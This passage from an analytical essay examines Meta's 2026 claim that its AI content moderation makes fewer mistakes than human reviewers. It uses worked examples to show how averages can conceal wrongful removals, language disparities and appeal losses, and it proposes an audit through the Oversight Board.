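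*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) restated the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that automated moderation should be highly transparent. Their follow-up, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace*, begins with a statistic about the errors of Meta's terrorism detection. The public learned of this statistic because the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked internal documents. A leak can expose a serious problem, but outsiders can't use a single leaked figure to check whether the company has fixed it.

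### Meta's claim of fewer mistakes

Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported in June that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review. Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review work for certain content formats by the end of the year, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026).

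In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess". According to the summary in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), they said the AI systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had shrunk to half their former size, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

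Meta denied that its moderation was dysfunctional. It told the Guardian that in its latest tests, the new systems made an average of 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more violations.

Like Anthropic's figure of 85% fewer rerouted biology requests, these percentages are hard to interpret without the counts behind them. "Mistakes" could mean only wrongful removals, or it could include missed violations. Suppose there are 1,300 violations in a test, and human reviewers find 900 of them and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts. Both AI columns in the table fit Meta's statement:

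| | Human reviewers | AI, if mistakes are wrongful removals | AI, if mistakes include misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 900 | 990 | 990 |
| Violations missed | 400 | 310 | 310 |
| Harmless posts removed | 100 | 87 | 125 |
| Mistakes, as defined | 100 or 500 | 87 | 435 |

Under the second definition, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but removes 25% more harmless posts. Meta's claim and the employees' complaint about wrongful removals could then both be true. The phrase "when enforcing against violating content" fits the first definition somewhat better but doesn't rule out the second.

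Both accounts could also be true if the AI made fewer mistakes than humans overall but more in some languages. For example, if humans made 80 mistakes in English and 20 in other languages, and the AI made 60 and 27, the AI's total would be 13% lower, but its mistakes in other languages would be 35% higher. The language breakdown that the DSA requires could help reveal such a pattern, but only for official EU languages.

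Meta's tests may not reflect what users experience either. If humans wrongly remove 100 posts and the company restores 40 after appeals, 60 stay down. If an AI system wrongly removes 87 but the company restores only 20, because fewer people are available to handle appeals, 67 stay down. The AI system is more accurate, but more users permanently lose posts that broke no rule.

Neither side has provided enough evidence. The employees saw problems that an average can conceal, but they gave no counts, and people notice failures more readily than routine correct decisions. Some of them may also fear for their jobs. Meta has counts but has published only two ratios, and it has an interest in defending the change. It hasn't explained who decided which posts were "actual violations" in its tests. If ordinary reviewers decided, the test partly measured how well one group of reviewers agreed with another.

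The comparison with humans will also become harder to repeat. As Meta cuts its review teams, the remaining reviewers may handle mostly difficult cases and make more mistakes. A future AI system could then outperform human reviewers by a wider margin without being better than the current one. Meta could prevent this by keeping the posts from its 2026 tests, and the human decisions on them, as a reference set.

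The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, is in a better position than most outsiders to examine the claim. It has early, confidential access to the rollout of Meta's new system, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board has called for independent oversight during the transition and for enough data to assess performance accurately. It is also asking the public how to audit language models and how they compare with human reviewers and existing classifiers.

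Meta's November statement covers only the comparison with humans. To show how the boundary has moved, the company would also have to run its previous classifiers on the same posts and report wrongful removals and misses separately for each rule and language. The Board could ask for those results and publish the totals without revealing individual posts or how the system works.
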